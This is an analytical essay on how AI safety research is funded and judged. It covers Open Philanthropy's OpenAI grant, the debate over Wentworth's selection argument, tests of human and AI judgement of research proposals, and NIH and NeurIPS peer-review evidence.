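Open Philanthropy based its view of OpenAI's importance largely on the opinions of its technical advisers. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this, which allowed readers to discount the advice but didn't supply an independent opinion.

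Within weeks, Hoffman (2017) criticized the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counting it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI didn't much need the money and mainly gained a respected funder's endorsement of it as a safety project. Open Philanthropy had kept its 2016 grant to MIRI small partly to avoid signalling too much support. Its explanation of the far larger OpenAI grant discusses the size at some length but doesn't address the risk of signalling too much support.

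Critics later objected that OpenAI had sped up AI development and left the world less time to prepare. Karnofsky has agreed that faster progress is bad in that respect, all else being equal. He described the board seat as a chance to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. A participant in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The same person thought critics were wrong to think that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. That seems right, because OpenAI was already more than a year old and had significant funding from other sources. The grant's value then depends mostly on what Karnofsky achieved on the board and whether his presence made OpenAI look safer than it was.

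Outsiders can't settle either question. The funder planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", which was the right test, but board discussions are confidential, and even those present may not know what would have happened without one member. OpenAI's decision in 2024 to disband one of its safety teams suggests that any early influence had limits, though it doesn't show that the influence was worthless in 2018.

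In 2017, the funder correctly foresaw how important OpenAI could become and expected that the two organisations might disagree. Hoffman foresaw the problem of endorsement. But nobody had a good way to estimate the most important factor, which was how much one board member could change. A larger grant would hardly have helped, since OpenAI was offering one seat.

### Wentworth's argument that the field selects easy problems

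Three cases can't show whether the field tends to choose badly. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks it does, and Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) gives an explanation that doesn't depend on any particular failure. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humanity must solve some hard problems to survive AI that is much more capable than people, and most alignment researchers are working on something else.
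2. Anyone can see whether a project has produced results, but hardly anyone can tell whether it has made survival more likely.
3. People who work on the hard problems often have nothing to show for it, so they give up or lose their funding. People who work on easier problems have results, so they carry on.
4. AI companies adopt the theories of safety that are most compatible with building AI quickly.
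5. Newcomers who glimpse a hard problem and see no way to start tend to turn back to an easier one, and then find a justification.
6. The field has recruited heavily from university student groups, whose members mostly lack the technical knowledge to find a way to start.

Wentworth illustrates the selection effect with two imaginary beginners. Alice studies how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even when someone could have tampered with the sensors that would expose a lie. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate between AI systems, produces some small but tangible results and stays, so over time the field fills up with people like him.

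Wentworth admits that this could happen even if Bob's work were more valuable. Selection explains why researchers would gather around tractable problems, but not why those would be the wrong problems. Whether they are the wrong problems depends on the claim at the top of the list, which Wentworth assumes in this post and leaves for other essays to defend.

If that claim is true, doubling the budget does little to correct the imbalance. Suppose 100 researchers enter the field, half of them on hard problems. Each year half of those on hard problems leave, but only a tenth of the others do. After three years, about 6 people are still on hard problems and 36 on easier ones. Twice the money and twice the entrants would leave about 13 on hard problems and 73 on easier ones. If funders instead persuaded four-fifths of the researchers on hard problems to stay each year, and kept the field's total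 at about 43 people, about 18 would be on hard problems and 25 on easier ones. Retaining these researchers would add more work on hard problems than doubling the budget would, but funders would also keep paying some people who are making no progress.

The earlier cases fit the argument only partly. MIRI's researchers abandoned a hard problem because they were making too little progress, but their largest funder had just increased its support, so lack of money wasn't the reason. DeepMind's team moved away from sparse autoencoders after checking whether they were useful, even though they had produced plenty of visible results. That team worked for a large company and didn't need a grantmaker to renew its salaries, which may have made it easier to publish bad news.

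### What the critics replied

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, compared Wentworth's complaint with early criticism of neural networks. Some specialists in language and vision insisted for years that the networks only matched surface patterns and that making them bigger had nothing to do with real intelligence. Their complaints were reasonable, because the networks did fail at simple reasoning. But the networks kept improving, and research that aimed more directly at "real" understanding did no better, which suggests that work can still lead to progress on a hard problem when it doesn't seem to address the hardest part.

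Gao also pointed out that most papers at any large AI conference contribute nothing to general intelligence, yet AI has advanced extremely fast. A field can waste most of its effort and still succeed if a few people do good work. Wentworth answered that alignment has a worse problem because its most popular ideas are bad. Gao replied that the same had been true of AI, where many academics disliked GPT-2, the 2019 language model, and few noticed an early paper on how performance improves with scale.

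The comparison with neural networks is a good reason to distrust confident dismissals. It is less useful as a forecast, because people remember the critics who were wrong about neural networks and have mostly forgotten the critics of ideas that failed. AI researchers could also quickly check whether a bigger model made fewer errors, a test that alignment researchers can't run on methods for controlling systems that don't exist yet. When pressed, Wentworth made an exception for interpretability and thought it might be on track to solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long.

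If Gao is right that nobody can pick out the few valuable projects in advance, spending more money in the same way should produce roughly proportionally more good work, which strengthens the case for a larger budget. But Gao also thinks reviewers can often recognise bad work beforehand. If they can, the case is weaker, because a funder could improve its results without spending more.

Another critic, reviewing Wentworth's post a year later, argued that much of what Wentworth condemns is sensible prioritisation. Suppose that solving a hard problem would be worth 1,000 units of good, and a project has one chance in 1,000 of solving it. That project is worth 1 unit on average, while a project with an even chance of solving a problem worth 10 units is worth 5. A funder would be right to choose the second, more tractable project, and to fund more like it with a bigger budget. Wentworth would object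 to the figure of 10, since he thinks most such work is worth almost nothing for AI that is much more capable than people. The disagreement is about the value of particular agendas, and it can't be resolved by observing which ones attract researchers.

The same critic said Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of the MATS scholars entering the field. Wentworth's proposal to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and let them form a mostly separate community also drew objections. Theorists who rarely test their ideas can spend years on elegant mathematics that has no use, and a separate community might make this worse. Any increase in funding for theory would then need to include ways to find out when an idea isn't working.

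Some people who wanted more theoretical research rejected Wentworth's dismissal of everything else. One organiser of a conference he had praised thought theory might be crucial but could also arrive too late, and that experimental work might succeed where theory failed. Another researcher valued both kinds of work but thought an extra person would now do more good in theory, because so few people were doing it. On this view, doubling every agenda's budget would be useful, but putting the new money mainly into theory would be better, and a funder could do that without deciding that its past grants had been wrong.

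### Bad choices and lost bets

A funding choice is bad if the funder could have known at the time that the money had better uses. A good choice can also fail, and for long shots the result of one grant is almost no evidence of whether the choice was good or bad. Suppose one funder's long shots succeed 10% of the time and another's only 2%. A single failure is about equally likely from either. Even 20 failures in a row would happen to the better funder 12% of the time and to the worse one 67% of the time. AI safety has far fewer than 20 finished agendas that one funder chose in the same way.

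It is more practical to judge the decision itself by asking what the funder knew, whether it looked for contrary evidence and what it said would change its mind. The 2016 MIRI grant does well by this standard. The funder published its doubts and said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support beyond two or three years without a stronger case. It is less clear that the funder held to this, because it relied heavily on one favourable review and later increased its support without describing a new result.

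Learning that an agenda won't work is valuable if funders learn it early enough to redirect the money. Suppose an agenda costs $10 million a year for five years and has a 20% chance of working. After the first year, a $1 million test could show whether to continue. If the test is always right, it saves the remaining $40 million in four cases out of five, for an average saving of $31 million after subtracting the cost of the test.

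Real tests sometimes reject agendas that would have worked. If this one rejects a quarter of them, the chance of success falls from 20% to 15%, and the test is worthwhile only if success is worth less than $660 million. When the goal is to prevent a global catastrophe, a funder might reasonably ignore a discouraging result from such a test. Smith and colleagues faced the same difficulty, writing that fundamental flaws in a method are extremely hard to distinguish from fixable ones. They kept sparse autoencoders as a tool and listed the kinds of progress that would lead them to resume the research.

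Other people can learn from a failure only if they know what was tried. DeepMind's team described its data, its comparisons and the variations that didn't help, so anyone with a better autoencoder can repeat the test. MIRI kept most of its failed project private and didn't know why the project had failed. A researcher MIRI had supported later complained that many people took its announcement to mean that all agent foundations-style research was hopeless, although MIRI had given up on a different project.

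## Tests of expert and AI judgement on AI safety research

A funder can choose better only if someone can tell strong safety research from weak research before it is done. Researchers have started to test whether experts and AI models can do this. Nearly all the tests compare one person's judgement with another's, because there is no agreed measure of the value of finished safety research. These tests therefore measure reviewer agreement rather than selection accuracy (r in the simple model), since reviewers can agree and all be wrong.

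### A survey of 105 research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked which kinds of technical safety work were most promising. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written important papers in the field, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the subjects they knew best and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with two statements about areas within them. The first, used to measure importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, used to measure tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

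| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.0 | 4.3 | 21.3 | 3–4 |
| Tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers | 4.7 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.7 | 4.2 | 19.7 | 9 |
| Finding capabilities that a model hides | 4.4 | 4.3 | 18.6 | 16 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.4 | 4.0 | 17.5 | 7–8 |
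| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.7 | 3.2 | 11.8 | 10 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.4 | 3.2 | 10.9 | 6–7 |
| Mathematics of how training finds solutions | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 3 |

Practical testing and monitoring did best, and the mathematical theory of machine learning came last. Decision theory, which is part of agent foundations, was 53rd of the 76 areas ranked. Another 29 areas, including all those on privacy and fairness, had too few answers to rank.

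The order at the top is fragile because only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have dropped to sixth. The result for finding hidden capabilities is firmer because 16 people rated that area and gave similar answers.

Some of the average ratings conceal strong disagreement. The importance ratings for feature and circuit analysis, the branch of interpretability closest to the work on sparse autoencoders, had a variance of 2.95. Answers spread evenly over the five options would have had a variance of about 2, so the seven respondents seem to have been mostly enthusiasts and sceptics. A funder that relied on the average would treat this disputed agenda as mediocre.

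The wording of the second statement also favours problems that researchers already know how to approach, because it asks for measurable progress within two years. Wentworth complains about this same tendency. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions may have put long-term research at a disadvantage. Respondents may also have favoured their own subjects, though the low scores for machine learning theory suggest that not all of them did.

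A scale from 1 to 5 can't capture a heavy tail. Someone who thinks one agenda is worth a thousand times as much as another still can't give it more than a 5. Funders could use the survey to find areas they have overlooked, but not to work out how much money each should get. O'Brien and colleagues had no later results to compare the ratings with, so the survey can't be used to estimate r.

### Do researchers prefer the same proposals?

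In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models had a narrower skill, choosing between individual proposals. To do this, they first had to find out which proposals experienced safety researchers preferred.

The study started with 93 project ideas that professional researchers had written for a fellowship at Anthropic. The company's model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred what questions might have prompted these ideas and wrote new proposals to answer them. Several rounds of filtering left 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

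Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four researchers on each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. This let Baig and colleagues compare each researcher's preferences with those of the pair they had not talked to.

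Before the discussions, researchers in different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, they agreed 49% of the time across all judgements. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion. The increase from 53% to 68% therefore comes partly from discussion and partly from excluding about four-fifths of the judgements. The 68% is based on only about 60 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

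For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

That figure is for easy cases. A confident reviewer who gives one proposal a 4 and another a 2 has usually seen a large difference between them. A funder's hard decisions are about projects close to its funding bar, which have similar scores, and the filters removed such pairs. On typical pairs from the same set, agreement was close to chance.

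The estimate is uncertain even for easy cases. In many pairs, no researcher from the other discussion had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues had to combine scores from different people. They think this slightly understates agreement, which was 83% on the 50 pairs they could check directly. But when they left out four proposals that appeared especially often, agreement fell to about 70%. The test also largely reflects the taste of two of the ten researchers, who supplied 65 of the 92 preferences.

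Agreement on real applications could be well above 53%, because an open call attracts some applications that almost any reviewer would reject, whereas one model wrote all 135 of these proposals and discarded most of its weaker attempts. But the filtering favoured proposals that resembled existing human ones, and the researchers gave a 5 only 20 times in 1,071 scores. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether experts can recognise a rare, unusual success, which is what a hits-based funder most needs to do.

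### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. About a third were avoidable. In these, one researcher had misread the proposal (17%) or didn't know about earlier work (9%), or both found the text confusing (6%). More time and clearer writing would prevent many of them.

In 23% of cases, the researchers disagreed because they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Experiments might eventually settle these disputes, but a funder has to decide before anyone runs them. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and no experiment can settle how much a quality like novelty should count.

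One reader objected that the researchers had too little time to form a considered opinion. They had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. This is a fair objection to applying the results to large grants, which funders investigate for days or weeks. It matters less for quick screening, where reviewers may also have only minutes per application.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

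Low agreement is still a bad sign. Suppose each reviewer's scores have a correlation of r with the true values of the projects, and one reviewer's errors are unrelated to another's. Their scores then have a correlation of r² with each other. If values and scores follow bell curves, two reviewers will prefer the same one of two random proposals with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r²)/π.

If reviewers have an accuracy of r = 0.3, this gives 53% agreement, which is what Baig and colleagues found among the researchers before discussion. At r = 0.6 it gives 62%. The earlier examples of picking projects from a pile also started with an accuracy of 0.3. With a sample of this size, though, the data fit any accuracy from 0 to about 0.5.

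True accuracy could well be lower than this calculation suggests. Safety researchers often train in the same programmes and read the same papers, so they probably share some mistakes, which raise agreement without raising r. Ten reviewers who all overrate a fashionable method could agree perfectly and have an r of zero. The estimate also describes only a typical reviewer. Agreement would also be low if one reviewer were excellent and the other nine poor, and nobody could identify the excellent reviewer from the scores.

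The formula can't convert the 77% into a value of r, because it assumes random pairs, and Baig and colleagues selected theirs for being clear-cut.

Under the same assumptions, funders could cheaply improve their choices by averaging reviewers' scores. If six reviewers each have an accuracy of 0.3, their average score would have an accuracy of about 0.6. With a heavy tail, that improvement can be worth more than doubling the budget. But this works only if the reviewers make different mistakes, so six reviewers from the same circle might be little better than one. When Baig and colleagues averaged the original scores of two discussion partners, they found no improvement in agreement with other researchers, although the sample was small.

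### AI models as judges

Baig and colleagues gave the 92 pairs to 19 AI models. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, choosing the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%.

These scores look a lot like guessing. If 19 models chose at random for every pair, the highest score would typically be about 60%. The real models averaged 52%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing. But a change of instructions had almost as large an effect on Opus 5, which scored 51% when told to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62% when asked for its own opinion.

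The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question behind it, although they were instructed to judge the proposal on its merits. Only 18 of the 92 pairs contained two proposals for the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question on those pairs, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points. So some of the gap between models and people may come from how the models interpreted the task.

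The comparison also favoured people, because the researchers had talked to a colleague before settling on their scores, while each model worked alone. After a reader pointed this out, one of the test's creators agreed that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked first.

Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored only close to 50% on this test. A model with excellent judgement would also score badly if it disagreed with the researchers for good reasons.

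AI models do much better on a test that scores them by experimental results instead of people's preferences. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight research problems typical of AI development. Each model designed a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.4 times. However, Sherburn chose the problems in advance, while a funder has to decide which problems deserve money. None of the tasks involved judging a safety proposal, so a funder can't assume the same model would choose grants well.

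### When reviewers can't tell proposals apart

In an informal trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues used an earlier AI system to write 40 proposals and entered the two they liked best in the first selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. The selectors ranked one last and the other 37th of 74, and nobody noticed that AI had written them.

In a separate comparison, safety researchers preferred AI-written proposals to human-written ones about half the time. They also agreed with each other only about half the time, so they would probably have produced this result whether the two kinds were equally good or one was much better. Baig and colleagues concluded that the reviewers had needed more time and a chance to discuss the proposals.

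A funder could make the same mistake with its own grants. If reviewers give two agendas similar average scores, the agendas may be equally promising, or the reviewers may be unable to tell them apart. Having several people score the same proposals independently would help show which explanation is right.

### Can a test identify good researchers?

Funders also choose people, and MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* examines one way to do this, using applicants to its summer 2026 programme. Of these applicants, 393 took an optional selection test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted to work with, and 26% of the test-takers appeared on at least one mentor's list.

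A random applicant on a mentor's list had a higher test score than a random applicant left off 63% of the time (plausible range 57% to 69%). MATS also had an AI-graded score for research skills, technical ability and soft skills, which did about equally well at 62%. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so they seem to measure different things. If they are independent, combining them would raise the figure to roughly 68%.

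| Result on the test | Applicants | Share ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 12% |

The applicants flagged for misusing AI scored almost the same on average as those who exceeded expectations, but mentors ranked only three of the flagged applicants. Including the flagged applicants makes the test look less useful than it was for honest applicants. Their high scores also suggest that written tests will become less informative as more people use AI on them.

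The 63% might not hold for other groups of applicants. MATS had already screened out most of the roughly 2,200 people who applied, and those who took the optional test had stronger applications on average than those who didn't. MATS writes that mentors "looked past the score" of applicants who had misused AI, which suggests that mentors could see the scores. If so, some mentors may have ranked applicants highly because of their scores.

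Mentors also pick people who suit their own projects, and these may not be the best researchers. To measure how well the test predicts research ability, MATS would have to compare scores with the quality of applicants' later work. The fellows began only in summer 2026, so it is too early to do that.

### Forecasting what a donation would change

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, tried to predict the effect of a donation instead of the quality of a proposal. In July 2026 its AI forecaster examined 18 AI safety projects seeking money. For each, it estimated the chance of a particular public success by the end of 2028 if a donor gave none, part or all of the money requested.

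The forecaster estimates the counterfactual impact of the money, separately from the promise of the project, by making three estimates that differ only in the size of the donation. This separation is needed because donors tend to pick projects that already look likely to succeed, so projects with donations would do better than average even if the money made no difference.

The journalism group Tarbell would count as successful if official government documents or proceedings cited its journalists' new work at least twice. The forecaster put the chance at 78% with no donation, 79% with $50,000 and 81% with $171,000. Tarbell already had a budget of several million dollars, and a donor who looked only at the 81% would greatly overestimate what the gift achieved. For Timaeus, the forecaster noted that Resolution's large grant left little for a small donor to change.

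The forecasts depend heavily on the definition of success. FutureSearch mostly asked whether governments, AI companies or other outside organisations would publicly use or cite a project's work. Public use is closer to real influence than a reviewer's opinion is, but official bodies often use outside work without naming it. The forecaster repeatedly gave this as the main obstacle to success. For example, it estimated that many AI companies and government institutes already used the research group Transluce's tools privately, but expected few to say so in an official report. A project can therefore get a low forecast because organisations may not cite it, even if the research is good and the money would help.

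After 2028, someone could check whether the projects with high forecasts succeeded more often than those with low ones, although 18 projects would allow only a rough test. It will be much harder to check whether a donation made the predicted difference, because no one can observe how the same project would have done with a different amount of money.

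## Evidence from other research fields

Medical research has a much longer record than AI safety, with decades of scored applications, tens of thousands of grants, and countable results. Most studies use records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research.

The NIH is convenient to study because it follows a simple rule. Committees of scientists score the applications in their field, and the NIH turns each score into a percentile, with 0 as the best. Its institutes, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body, then fund applications in order of score until their money runs out.

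### What a grant changes near the cut-off

Economists estimate the effect of a research grant by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cut-off. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would exaggerate the effect, because the winners mostly had better projects to begin with. If an institute's money runs out at the 15th percentile, applications at the 14th and 16th are probably about equally good, so any later difference between them comes mostly from the grant. This method measures the value of the marginal grant, not of the best grants.

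Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) used this approach on applications for the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2000. They found that a grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They argued that the effect was small because many rejected applicants found money elsewhere, so the grant often affected who paid for the research more than whether it was done.

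Counting only the applicant's own papers misses some of the benefit, though. Ohio State News' *Federal research funding has positive ripple effects* describes research that tracked everyone who worked on a grant. The largest increase was in papers not directly related to the funded project, which often didn't include the lead researcher as an author. Among the people tracked, trainees had the largest percentage increase. Jacob and Lefgren also studied NIH fellowships for recent PhDs. According to *Taking Stock*, Sampat's review of research on NIH funding, winning one made people more likely to remain active researchers. In a young field short of people, that could matter more than one extra paper.

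*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studied whole research areas instead of individual applicants. It defined an area as one disease studied with one set of scientific methods. If ten applications from an area fall close to the funding cut-off, about five should win by chance. If seven win, the area gets two extra grants for reasons that have little to do with its promise. The paper used these extra grants to estimate the effect of money on patents by private companies.

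An extra $10 million for an area led to about 2.7 more patents, or roughly one for every two to three grants, though the plausible range runs from about zero to five patents. About half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. A 1% increase in funding seems to have produced only about 0.7% more patents citing the funded research. These were small changes in each area's budget, so they are weak evidence about what doubling it would do.

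The study also bears on the choice of agenda. Azoulay and colleagues found that the apparent return on money barely changed when they adjusted for differences between areas. It should have fallen if the NIH had directed more money to areas that were about to take off, so they suggest that the NIH may have been unable to anticipate which areas had the most potential. In terms of the agenda model, NIH committees may have been choosing good projects within areas without much idea of how to divide money between areas.

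The way a funder gives its money may matter too. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports selected scientists for longer periods and lets them change direction. In a comparison Sampat describes, Hughes scientists produced more highly cited papers than similar NIH-funded scientists, but also more flops. A hits-based funder would hope for this pattern, though Hughes may simply have picked more adventurous people.

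Evidence on the size of grants is less clear. *Big Science vs. Little Science* found that Canadian researchers with more funding had more impact, but funding explained at most 28% of the differences in impact. The Canadian grants were small, and earlier work on the NIH found that productivity levelled off once a researcher's funding passed $700,000 a year.

### If the lowest-ranked grants had never happened

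In 2025 Matthew Clancy of Open Philanthropy and three economists who had worked on the patent study examined a much larger budget change. As Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, they used 27 years of review scores to identify the lowest-ranked 40% of funded grants. They then looked for links between those grants and drugs approved since 2000.

According to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, 51% of the 557 drugs had a patent citing at least one paper from the lowest-ranked 40% of grants. This is weaker evidence for a large budget than it sounds, because a drug whose patents cite several NIH-funded papers is likely to cite a low-ranked one by chance. If rankings were meaningless and a drug's patents cited four such papers, there would be an 87% chance that at least one came from the bottom 40%. The actual proportion is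 close to that, since about 59% of the drugs cited any NIH-funded paper and 51% cited a low-ranked one. The economists also point out that a citation doesn't show that the drug depended on the paper.

Direct links between grants and drugs are more informative. Forty drugs had a patent that acknowledged NIH support, and 14 of them (35%) involved a low-ranked grant. That is close to the 40% expected if rank made no difference, although 40 drugs is a small sample. Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* adds that drugs linked to the low-ranked grants were no less valuable than the others. It seems that either the NIH could have funded applications ranked well below its top choices without a steep fall in quality, or its reviewers were poor at ranking the applications that were good enough to fund.

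### Do review scores predict results?

Two studies of nearly the same data seem to have opposite results. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. They included only funded projects so that differences in results couldn't come from some applicants getting money and others not. Among applicants with similar records, projects with review scores about ten percentile points worse had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. Sampat considers this the strongest evidence that NIH review works.

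Reviewers were even better at predicting rare successes. The same difference in score was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. This is encouraging for hits-based giving because it suggests that reviewers can identify some of these successes in advance. Oddly, the scores didn't help to screen out papers that hardly anyone cited, once the applicants' records were taken into account.

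*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Among these grants, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When a grant from the more-cited half was compared with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

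Both findings can be true. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations. With more than 100,000 grants, an effect of that size is easy to detect. But individual grants typically differed by hundreds of citations, so the score is a weak predictor of which of two grants will do better. Fang and colleagues also removed the applications with poor scores, which are the easiest to tell from the good ones. Even in their data, grants scoring 2 or better outperformed the rest.

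They also suspected that part of the link arose only because citations became more common over the years while the NIH became stricter. This objection is weaker, since Li and Agha found much the same result when they compared only grants that the same committee had judged in the same year.

These figures allow a rough estimate of selection accuracy, the r in the model of picking projects from a pile. Fang and colleagues' 1% implies a correlation of 0.1 between scores and citations, and Li and Agha's results imply about 0.15. Both underestimate the correlation across all applications because neither study includes the rejected ones. A standard correction, which assumes that the same relationship holds for rejected applications, raises them to between 0.2 and 0.3.

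The distribution of citations also gives a value for s, the heaviness of the tail. The average grant had 2.5 times as many citations as the median grant, so s is about 1.4 if the distribution is lognormal. At that value, a funder that accepts one application in ten would have to raise r from 0.3 to about 0.6 to gain as much as it would from doubling its budget. That would be a very large improvement in judgement for a funder whose reviewers are already experts.

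The NIH data also give a direct estimate of the effect of doubling a budget. If an institute that funded grants up to the 10th percentile continued to the 20th, the new grants would score ten points worse on average and should each receive about 19% fewer citations. Twice the money would then support research with about 1.8 times the citations. However, this estimate counts everything the funded projects produce, and Jacob and Lefgren's work suggests that much of it would have happened without the grants.

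About 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than 50 and got money only because NIH staff made an exception. These grants did better than their scores predicted, perhaps because the staff knew something the committees missed. This hints that staff judgment could improve selection, but the staff made exceptions so rarely that we can't assume they would choose as well with half the budget.

### How often reviewers agree

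Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated NIH review panels and had 43 reviewers judge 25 applications for cancer research. Different reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. But all 25 projects had eventually won NIH money, so the reviewers were ranking applications that were all fairly good. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, put the usual correlation between two reviewers' scores at 0.2 to 0.4 across funders.

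The AI conference NeurIPS ran a similar test on finished papers. In 2014, two committees independently judged 166 of the same submissions and disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. They agreed on the other 74%, but because they accepted less than a quarter of the papers, random choices would have produced about 65% agreement. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with a similar result. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.8% agreement that year.

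Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who organised the 2014 experiment, later counted the papers' citations. The reviewers' scores correlated with citations for rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but not for accepted papers. The reviewers could recognise weak work but couldn't rank the good work, which is similar to what Fang and colleagues found for grants.

Agreement can also make reviewers look more accurate than they are. The formula in the discussion of safety proposals converts a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 between reviewers into an accuracy of about 0.45 to 0.63 for each reviewer. The NIH records suggest an accuracy of only 0.2 or 0.3, even though an NIH score averages the opinions of a whole committee and should be more accurate than one person's. Shared mistakes could explain the gap. So could luck, because two reviewers can agree about everything foreseeable in a project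 and still not know how it will turn out. Citations are also an imperfect measure of what the reviewers were trying to predict.

Another problem in a small field is that reviewers often know the applicants. Sampat describes a study of this at the NIH by Li (2018). Reviewers favoured applicants whose research was close to their own, but they also knew more about the quality of that research, and this knowledge improved funding decisions more than the favouritism harmed them. Excluding everyone with a connection to an applicant could therefore make a funder's choices worse.

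### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't rank good applications, Fang and colleagues suggest that they identify the best 20% and that the NIH then choose among these at random or according to its priorities. *Research Funding*, an essay advocating such a modified lottery, argues that review is hardly better than chance within this group. New Zealand's Health Research Council was already using a lottery for its Explorer Grants when Fang and colleagues wrote.

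In the model of picking projects from a pile, suppose a funder with 1,000 applications and money for 100 uses a partial lottery, choosing 100 at random from its reviewers' top 200. With r = 0.3 and s = 1, it gets 14.7% of the total value, compared with 16.3% if it funds the top 100, a loss of about a tenth. With r = 0.6, it would lose nearly a fifth. A lottery is therefore reasonable for a funder that has good evidence its reviewers are poor, but wasteful for one whose reviewers are good.

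The time reviewers save could make up for some of the loss. A lottery would also prevent favouritism among applicants near the bar. But the most cited NIH research came disproportionately from applications with the very best scores, so a lottery that included those applications would throw away the most useful information reviewers have. It would make more sense to fund the few outstanding applications directly and draw lots among the rest.

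### Predicting which ideas will work

Studies of past grants can't separate the quality of an idea from the skill of the people who proposed it. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) avoided this problem by giving 43 researchers ideas to carry out that weren't their own. Each researcher chose topics related to language models and was randomly assigned an idea within those topics from either a human expert or an AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers about them. Other experts then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

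| Average score out of 10 | Idea | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Reviewers clearly preferred the AI system's ideas to the human ones before anyone had tested them. Afterwards the AI ideas scored lower than the human ones, although with 43 projects that difference could be chance. The fall in the AI ideas' scores was too large to be chance, and it showed that reviewers had overrated AI-written ideas as a group. This wasn't an ordinary case of the optimizer's curse, because Si and colleagues didn't pick the highest-scoring ideas for the researchers to carry out.

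On most measures, an idea's score before the work correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. Among AI-generated ideas, those that reviewers had found more exciting tended to produce less exciting results. A funder would have learned little from the first scores. The AI system was based on a model from 2024, so the result is better evidence about reviewers than about the ideas that current models produce.

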